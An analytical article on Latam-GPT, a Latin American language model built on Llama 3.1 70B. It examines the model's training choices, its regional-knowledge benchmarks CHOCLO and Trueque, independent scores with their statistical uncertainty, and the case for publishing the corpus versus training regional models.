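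The model learns to imitate the example answers it is trained on, so it matters who writes them. Someone has to decide how long an answer should be, whether to address the user as *tú* or *vos*, and which requests to refuse. Political questions are harder, because a Chilean and a Bolivian might write quite different answers about the War of the Pacific, in which Bolivia lost its coast to Chile. If another language model wrote the examples, its developer's preferences could enter Latam-GPT without anyone deciding to include them.

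CENIA started from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B rather than Instruct, which Meta had trained on human feedback over several rounds. That training included supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the answer people preferred in each pair. Latam-GPT did not inherit those preferences through its starting parameters, so CENIA had more freedom to set its own, but it also started without Meta's safety training.

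Sainz and colleagues built two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Latxa, one from plain Llama and one from Instruct, using the same Basque text and English instructions. The plain Llama version gave unsafe answers to 44 per cent of dangerous requests in Basque, compared with 24 per cent for the Instruct version. On a test of social bias in Basque, where higher is better, the plain Llama version scored 52 per cent and the Instruct version 71 per cent. The safety test was small (all the rates are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 requests), and CENIA may have included safety examples of its own. The result still gives developers a good reason to follow the card's advice about adding filters.

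Florez's slides list DPO as a third stage for Latam-GPT, after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The published model's name includes "SFT" but not "DPO", and LatamGPT's page had no DPO version in late July 2026, so CENIA had probably not completed that stage, or at least had not released the result.

DPO could use Latin American preferences directly. One way to collect them would be to follow the Latxa team's work in Basque. In two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers compared pairs of answers and made 12,890 judgments, which the team published for others to train on. CENIA has gathered questions from Latin American users through a chat service called Copuchat, but Florez says they are for testing the model, not training it.

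## Whether the model knows Latin America better

Latam-GPT answers factual questions about Latin America slightly more accurately than the chat version of Llama that Meta made from the same base model. On CENIA's largest test of regional facts, it got 39.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 37.6 per cent for Meta's version. It did much worse than Meta's version on most general tests in Spanish.

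CENIA released the weights without any scores. The scores here come from Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who blogs as vgaraujov. He published them in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* soon after the release. Araujo once wrote a paper with Álvaro Soto, who directs CENIA, and Marcelo Mendoza, who leads the project's work on tests, but he did this evaluation independently.

### CHOCLO and Trueque

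CHOCLO has 104,847 questions about food, plants and animals, geography, traditions and public figures. According to Florez's slides, the team took popular subjects related to Latin America from Wikidata and linked them in a knowledge graph, a network of simple facts. One link might connect a dish to the state it comes from, and software can turn that link into a question with a short answer.

LatamQA, the multiple-choice test by Karmim and colleagues, draws on similar material and gives an idea of what such questions look like:

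- In which Mexican state is the *memela*, a thick maize tortilla with toppings, a traditional dish? (Puebla)
- What is *glíglico*, and in which book does it appear? (An invented language in Julio Cortázar's novel *Rayuela*)
- In which Mexican state is the novel *Falsa liebre* set? (Veracruz)

In CHOCLO, the model has to write the answer itself, whereas LatamQA gives it four options. Guessing scores 25 per cent on LatamQA but almost nothing on CHOCLO, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly.

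CHOCLO's questions come in three levels of difficulty. The number of questions is divisible by three, and each model's overall score is very close to the simple average of its scores at the three levels, so the team probably wrote an easy, an intermediate and a hard question for each of 34,949 subjects. Florez's slides list "200K questions and answers", nearly twice the published number of questions, perhaps because that total includes questions and answers separately.

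To build Trueque ("barter"), the team spent six months collecting questions and answers from Latin American users of Copuchat, a chat service whose name plays on *copucha*, Chilean slang for gossip. The team then cleaned and filtered them. The total is 2,000 according to the slides, and the public beta version has 500, which people have reviewed.

Trueque probably reflects how people use a model better than CHOCLO does, because Trueque's users chose what to ask. But people who try an AI project's chat service are unlikely to be typical of the region, and Florez doesn't break them down by country or age. CHOCLO covers far more subjects, including many that few people would ask about.

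Scoring open answers is harder than scoring multiple choice. CENIA scores CHOCLO answers by combining a count of shared words, a numerical comparison of meaning and a language model's judgment. If the expected answer is "Puebla", a word count may underrate the correct reply "It is a traditional dish from the state of Puebla", because only one word matches. A comparison of meaning might overrate "Oaxaca", because Puebla and Oaxaca are both Mexican states and appear in similar texts. A language model can usually judge both cases correctly, but it makes other mistakes.

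### Araujo's results

Araujo compared Latam-GPT with three other models trained to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The Gemma and Qwen models are less than half the size of Latam-GPT and about two years newer than its base model. All the tests were in Spanish.

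| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, overall | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | – | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| CHOCLO, intermediate | – | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | – | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge and reasoning) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
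| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

EQ-Bench has its own scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages. Gemma's HeadQA score is lower than guessing would give. Araujo got the same result in three runs and treats it as a fault in the testing.

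For CHOCLO and Trueque, Araujo used only the third part of CENIA's method. One model, gpt-5.4-mini, judged whether each reply was equivalent to the expected answer. The scores are therefore not official CHOCLO or Trueque scores, though gpt-5.4-mini judged all four models. Gemma and Qwen ran with their step-by-step reasoning mode off, so they might do better in normal use.

An earlier version of the post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, called the Llama model in this comparison Latam-GPT's "base". It was Llama Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned model. The scores are the same in both versions of the post, but the correction changes what they show. Araujo first concluded that CENIA's regional training had made the model worse at general reasoning, then presented this as a hypothesis in the later version.

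### How big the regional gain is

A test is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, so part of any difference between two models is luck. The standard error estimates how much a difference would typically vary from one such sample to another. For two models with scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions, it is:

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

For Latam-GPT and Llama on CHOCLO:

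SE = √[ (0.395 × 0.605 + 0.376 × 0.624) / 104,847 ] ≈ 0.0021

The standard error is 0.21 percentage points. The lead of 1.9 points is about nine times as large, and researchers usually consider a difference of two standard errors probably not due to chance.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and CHOCLO's probably aren't. A model with no information about a dish is likely to miss all three questions about it. In the worst case, each group of three would count as one question, and the standard error would rise to 0.37 points. The lead would still be five times the standard error.

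On Trueque, Latam-GPT leads Llama by 2.6 points, or 13 questions out of 500. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. That standard error is slightly too large because its formula ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A test that accounts for this uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Even then, the lead would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only if there were fewer than about 44 such questions, which would be remarkably few. Gemma's lead of 12.8 points over Latam-GPT is four standard errors, so it is very probably real.

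The lead on CHOCLO is reliable but small. A big enough test can detect tiny differences, because the standard error halves when the number of questions quadruples. Latam-GPT got about 2,000 more questions right than Llama, or roughly one in every 50 asked, which is equivalent to fixing three of every 100 questions that Llama got wrong. By comparison, Latxa gained 24 points on knowledge of the Basque Country, though on a multiple-choice test.

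Latam-GPT gained 2.7 points over Llama on easy questions, 1.6 on intermediate ones and only 1.3 on hard ones, which is about 5 per cent more correct answers at each level. This is also a little surprising, because the gain should have been largest on hard questions if the corpus mainly supplied obscure facts that Llama had never seen. An even proportional improvement could come from better recall of facts that Llama had half learned, or from a difference in how the two models answer. For example, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than one that answers "I don't know", because CHOCLO doesn't penalise wrong answers.

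Araujo gives the regional corpus more credit than the scores support. According to Araujo's post, Gemma and Qwen trail on CHOCLO because facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions "were simply never in their training data". But Llama Instruct wasn't trained on CENIA's corpus either, and it beat Gemma by 6.3 points and Qwen by 10.5. So Llama already had most of Latam-GPT's lead over the two newer models. The CHOCLO scores follow model size, with both 70-billion-parameter models ahead of the 31-billion one and the 27-billion one last. Size is probably the main reason for the gaps, because larger models can store more rare facts.

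### The losses on general tests

Latam-GPT scored 15.7 points, or about 24 standard errors, below Llama Instruct on MMLU-ProX, a harder variant of the MMLU test that CENIA's team used in its experiments. On MGSM, the gap was 10 points, which is only 25 problems but still three standard errors. The two models scored about the same on HeadQA, a set of questions from Spanish exams for health workers.

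Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting but can't prove it, because Latam-GPT and Llama Instruct differ in two ways. Both started from the same base model. CENIA then trained its copy on the regional corpus and fine-tuned it, while Meta only fine-tuned its own. The gap between the two published models is therefore:

gap = effect of the regional training + (effect of CENIA's fine-tuning − effect of Meta's fine-tuning)

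Testing the published models measures only the combined effect of regional training and fine-tuning. Separating the two requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which were still missing from LatamGPT's page in late July. With those weights, anyone could run the same questions on the original Llama base model and on the version CENIA trained further, and the difference in results would be the effect of the regional training alone.

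Araujo argues indirectly that the regional training caused at least some of the fall in performance. Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama's MMLU score from 79.3 to 83.6 per cent. Fine-tuning tends to help slightly, so it is unlikely to explain a large fall.

This argument is weaker for MMLU-ProX. Meta reports a much bigger effect on MMLU-Pro, the English original of that test, where the base model scored 53.8 per cent and Llama Instruct 66.4. If CENIA's simpler fine-tuning brought no such improvement, and the effect is similar in Spanish, the difference in fine-tuning alone would account for about four-fifths of the 15.7-point gap. Forgetting probably contributed too, since CENIA's team saw it in its own experiments, but these scores can't show how much.

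Some of the gap could also come from the way Latam-GPT writes its answers. On MMLU-ProX and MGSM, a model has to write out its reasoning and end with an answer that the scoring software recognises. HeadQA, the one general test on which Latam-GPT kept up, only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. Around the end of June, a user reported on the model's Hugging Face page that it sometimes got stuck repeating the same token when used through an online service. StudioRose95's copy of the model card also warns that changing the conversation format can make answers end incorrectly.

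If faults like these affected Araujo's tests, they would have lowered the CHOCLO score as well, and 39.5 per cent would understate the model's knowledge. Reading a sample of the failed answers would settle this quickly. It would also help to know whether Araujo tested the original weights or the ones CENIA updated on 8 June.

The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model. A school that wants help with mathematics in Spanish would do better with Gemma 4, which also uses less than half the memory.

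### What a higher score says about representation

Cultural representation covers a region's facts, language and viewpoints. CHOCLO measures only the facts, and mainly those that somebody has entered in Wikidata.

This makes the corpus hard to test, because many Wikidata entries have a matching Wikipedia article, and both Meta's original training text and CENIA's collection probably included Wikipedia. Latam-GPT's gain on CHOCLO may therefore come from training on the same articles again, in which case the score would not show whether the theses, court decisions and library books that partners supplied made a difference. A better test would use questions about facts that appear in partners' documents but nowhere on the public web. CENIA could write one now, and outsiders could too once it publishes the corpus.

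CENIA made both the training text and the test, CHOCLO. This is common, and there is no evidence that CHOCLO's questions got into the corpus. But CENIA added question-and-answer material and synthetic text to the training data, and if it generated some of that from the same Wikidata subjects as CHOCLO, Latam-GPT would have been trained on very similar questions. Searching the published corpus for CHOCLO's questions would be an easy check.

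Then there is the judge. Using the same one for every model makes the comparison fair only if its mistakes affect every model equally. Suppose that Latam-GPT and Llama both really knew 35 per cent of the answers, and that the judge wrongly rejected 5 per cent of correct replies from each. Suppose it also wrongly accepted 7 per cent of Llama's incorrect replies but 10 per cent of Latam-GPT's, perhaps because Latam-GPT's were vaguer:

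- Llama: 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.07 = 37.8 per cent
- Latam-GPT: 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 39.8 per cent

A small difference in how the judge treats each model's wrong answers could produce the whole lead. These error rates are invented, and the bias could equally favor the other model. The standard error doesn't account for this bias, however many questions there are. People from several Latin American countries could grade a few hundred replies from each model to find the real rates.

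A judge can also be too strict with regional language. Passion fruit is *maracuyá* in much of South America, *chinola* in the Dominican Republic and *parchita* in Venezuela. If the expected answer is *maracuyá*, a judge that doesn't recognise *chinola* as a synonym will mark it wrong, penalising the kind of vocabulary Latam-GPT is meant to learn.

Some questions have more than one good answer. People in Oaxaca also consider the *memela* their own, so a model that answers Oaxaca instead of Puebla has hardly made a mistake. Oral traditions and disputed histories are even harder to test with one short answer per question.

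*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung, 2026) shows that the number of questions about a country can be a misleading measure of how well a test covers it. The paper examines all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers that OpenAI released in 2024. Of the 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and these seem to come from a single contributor. A model could therefore appear to be an expert on Colombia by learning a table of dates.

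Some of the paper's broader claims go too far. It states that every SimpleQA question requires evidence from English-language archives, but its own scoring gave every question the middle grade, meaning that sources in other languages exist. The count of Colombian questions doesn't depend on this claim, and CHOCLO needs the same kind of check. Software that generates questions from a database can produce thousands about dates and places, because databases contain so many of them. CHOCLO's subject list is fairly broad, but a breakdown by type of question would show how many are about customs rather than facts such as the locations of rivers.

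A model can also know regional facts and fill its answers with local references without answering as people in the region would. When Mora-Reyes and colleagues compared six models with Latin American internet users, ChatGPT used words associated with the region about five times as often as one set of users' answers and 14 times as often as the other. The researchers took this as a sign of superficial knowledge. The difference may partly reflect length and style, since people talking about their own country don't need to keep naming it.

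Nobody appears to have published results for Latam-GPT on stereotypes or regional vocabulary, the areas where facts from an encyclopedia would help least. The model's weights are public, so researchers could run Kawasaki's vocabulary test and the stereotype prompts by Robles and colleagues on it without waiting for CENIA.

### Results that are still missing

CENIA's technical report, apparently still unpublished, should include official scores. For now, the closest available substitute is a chart in Florez's slides, which compares Latam-GPT with models of between 20 billion and a trillion parameters on the project's own benchmark. The slides don't explain how the team scored the answers. They also use Gemma 3 to represent Google's open models, whereas Araujo tested its successor, which beat Latam-GPT on Trueque.

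No scores by country have been published either. They would be very useful, because the average can rise even if the model improved on Mexico and learned nothing about Honduras. The model card includes a warning that performance varies between countries, but no figures. Anyone with enough computing power could calculate the scores, since CHOCLO is public.

CHOCLO may still have too few questions about small countries to detect a lead of 1.9 points, which reaches two standard errors only on a test of about 5,200 questions or more. Each of the 20 places on the model card would have almost exactly that many if CHOCLO covered them equally, but Wikidata's coverage is unlikely to be that even. For a country with 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so only a much larger lead would be detectable.

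Araujo's evaluation covers only Spanish, so it does not measure how well the model answers in Portuguese, although Brazil was one of the two largest sources of text.

Latam-GPT also has no published comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Gemma 4's result on Trueque suggests that those models would easily outperform it on the kinds of questions people ask. Their results on CHOCLO are harder to predict. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than Llama 3.1 70B and so can store more rare facts, but the Gemma and Qwen results show that newer models don't necessarily get more of them right. Many current systems can also search the web, which would help with most questions taken from Wikidata, so a fair comparison would report results with and without search.

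### Whether to train a model or publish the data

Araujo argues that the project's lasting contribution may be its data instead of its model. Developers keep releasing better open models, and knowledge in one model's weights is hard to transfer to the next. But they could reuse a corpus with each new model by fine-tuning the model on it cheaply, putting examples from it in a prompt, or letting the model search it to answer questions. The first version of the post more bluntly describes a regional model as a "multi-million-dollar bet" that leading companies can match with a day of computing.

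The best evidence for this comes from Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*. One of the three works at CENIA. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a model with less than a twentieth of Latam-GPT's parameters, and gave it access to 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles about Latin American culture. The method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works like this:

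1. Software cuts the articles into passages of up to 512 tokens.
2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It does the same for the question and its four possible answers.
4. The software finds the five passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's and adds them to the prompt.
5. The small model reads the passages and picks an answer.

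The model's score on the matching LatamQA questions rose from 60.2 to 93.4 per cent without any change to its parameters. On 397 Portuguese articles about literature, it rose from 53.4 to 93.2 per cent.

They also tried turning the articles into a knowledge graph, which made prompts about a third as long. The best version that didn't use hints from the test questions scored 89.7 per cent, because the conversion lost some details. Building the graph from 51 million characters of text cost only €72 in fees. The same process would cost about €1.7 million for a corpus the size of CENIA's, but ordinary retrieval doesn't need a graph.

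These scores are close to a best case. The question writers worked from the same articles that the software searched, so the answer was always there, and the search covered only articles on the right topic. A real user's question may have no answer in the collection. Poulenard and colleagues also chose a small model with little prior knowledge, and a model can answer the test by ruling out wrong options instead of recalling the right one. Still, the 33-point gain is so much larger than Latam-GPT's 1.9 that retrieval looks like the better way to supply facts, even though the tests differ.

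Retrieval helps when somebody asks about a *memela*, but it does less for requests that don't prompt a search about Latin America, such as one for an example to use in a history lesson. The examples a model chooses, its use of *ustedes* or *vosotros*, and its assumptions about what is normal all depend mainly on its training. This is the strongest technical argument for training a regional model, but no published test yet shows whether Latam-GPT has improved in these respects.

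Florez makes a political case, predicting in the slides that by 2030 AI will do most knowledge work and that whoever owns the models will collect the profits while everyone else pays to use them. Florez also asks who will decide what a model censors and when it is withdrawn. Downloaded weights give some protection, since no company can raise their price or switch them off. But Latam-GPT is only partly independent, because it depends on Meta's licence and, according to TeleSemana, already runs on Microsoft's cloud.

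Training a model also builds skills that a team can't learn by publishing documents. A team that has trained a 70-billion-parameter model on hundreds of processors will find the next one easier. TVR reported that President Boric praised the project at its launch for letting Latin America take an active part in developing AI instead of only using it. Training is also needed to check the corpus, since no one can be sure it is good until someone has trained a model on it.

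Rivero points out that large companies could adapt their own models to Latin America at very little cost. Latam-GPT would then lose its main attraction, but people in the region would get better models. Otherwise, the region would still need its own model. Publishing the corpus makes it more likely that companies will adapt their models, though a company might use only a small part of it or filter out the least standard text.

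Araujo's claim that the data "doesn't expire" needs some qualification. Facts go out of date, and tests lose their value once their answers enter the training data of new models. Zahra and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that most of the questions and answers in one chart-reading test were in Anthropic's training text. CHOCLO is on the open web, so the same could happen to it. CENIA also collected roughly 1,500 Trueque questions that it did not include in the beta. It could keep these private for testing later models, which may partly solve the problem.

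A project can combine regional data with a newer base model. SEA-LION, the Southeast Asian project, built earlier versions on Llama and Gemma, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* describes training Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3 models on regional data. CENIA could likewise train a more recent base model on Corpus 1.0. That would probably improve the general scores more than any adjustment to the current version, and it would cost roughly as much as the first training run if the new model were of similar size.

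Other people can't do this until CENIA publishes the corpus. Araujo calls the data "a real public good", but for now CENIA controls access to most of it. Publication would also let Google or OpenAI train on the text without paying for it, and a library that gave its collection to a Latin American project may not have agreed to that.
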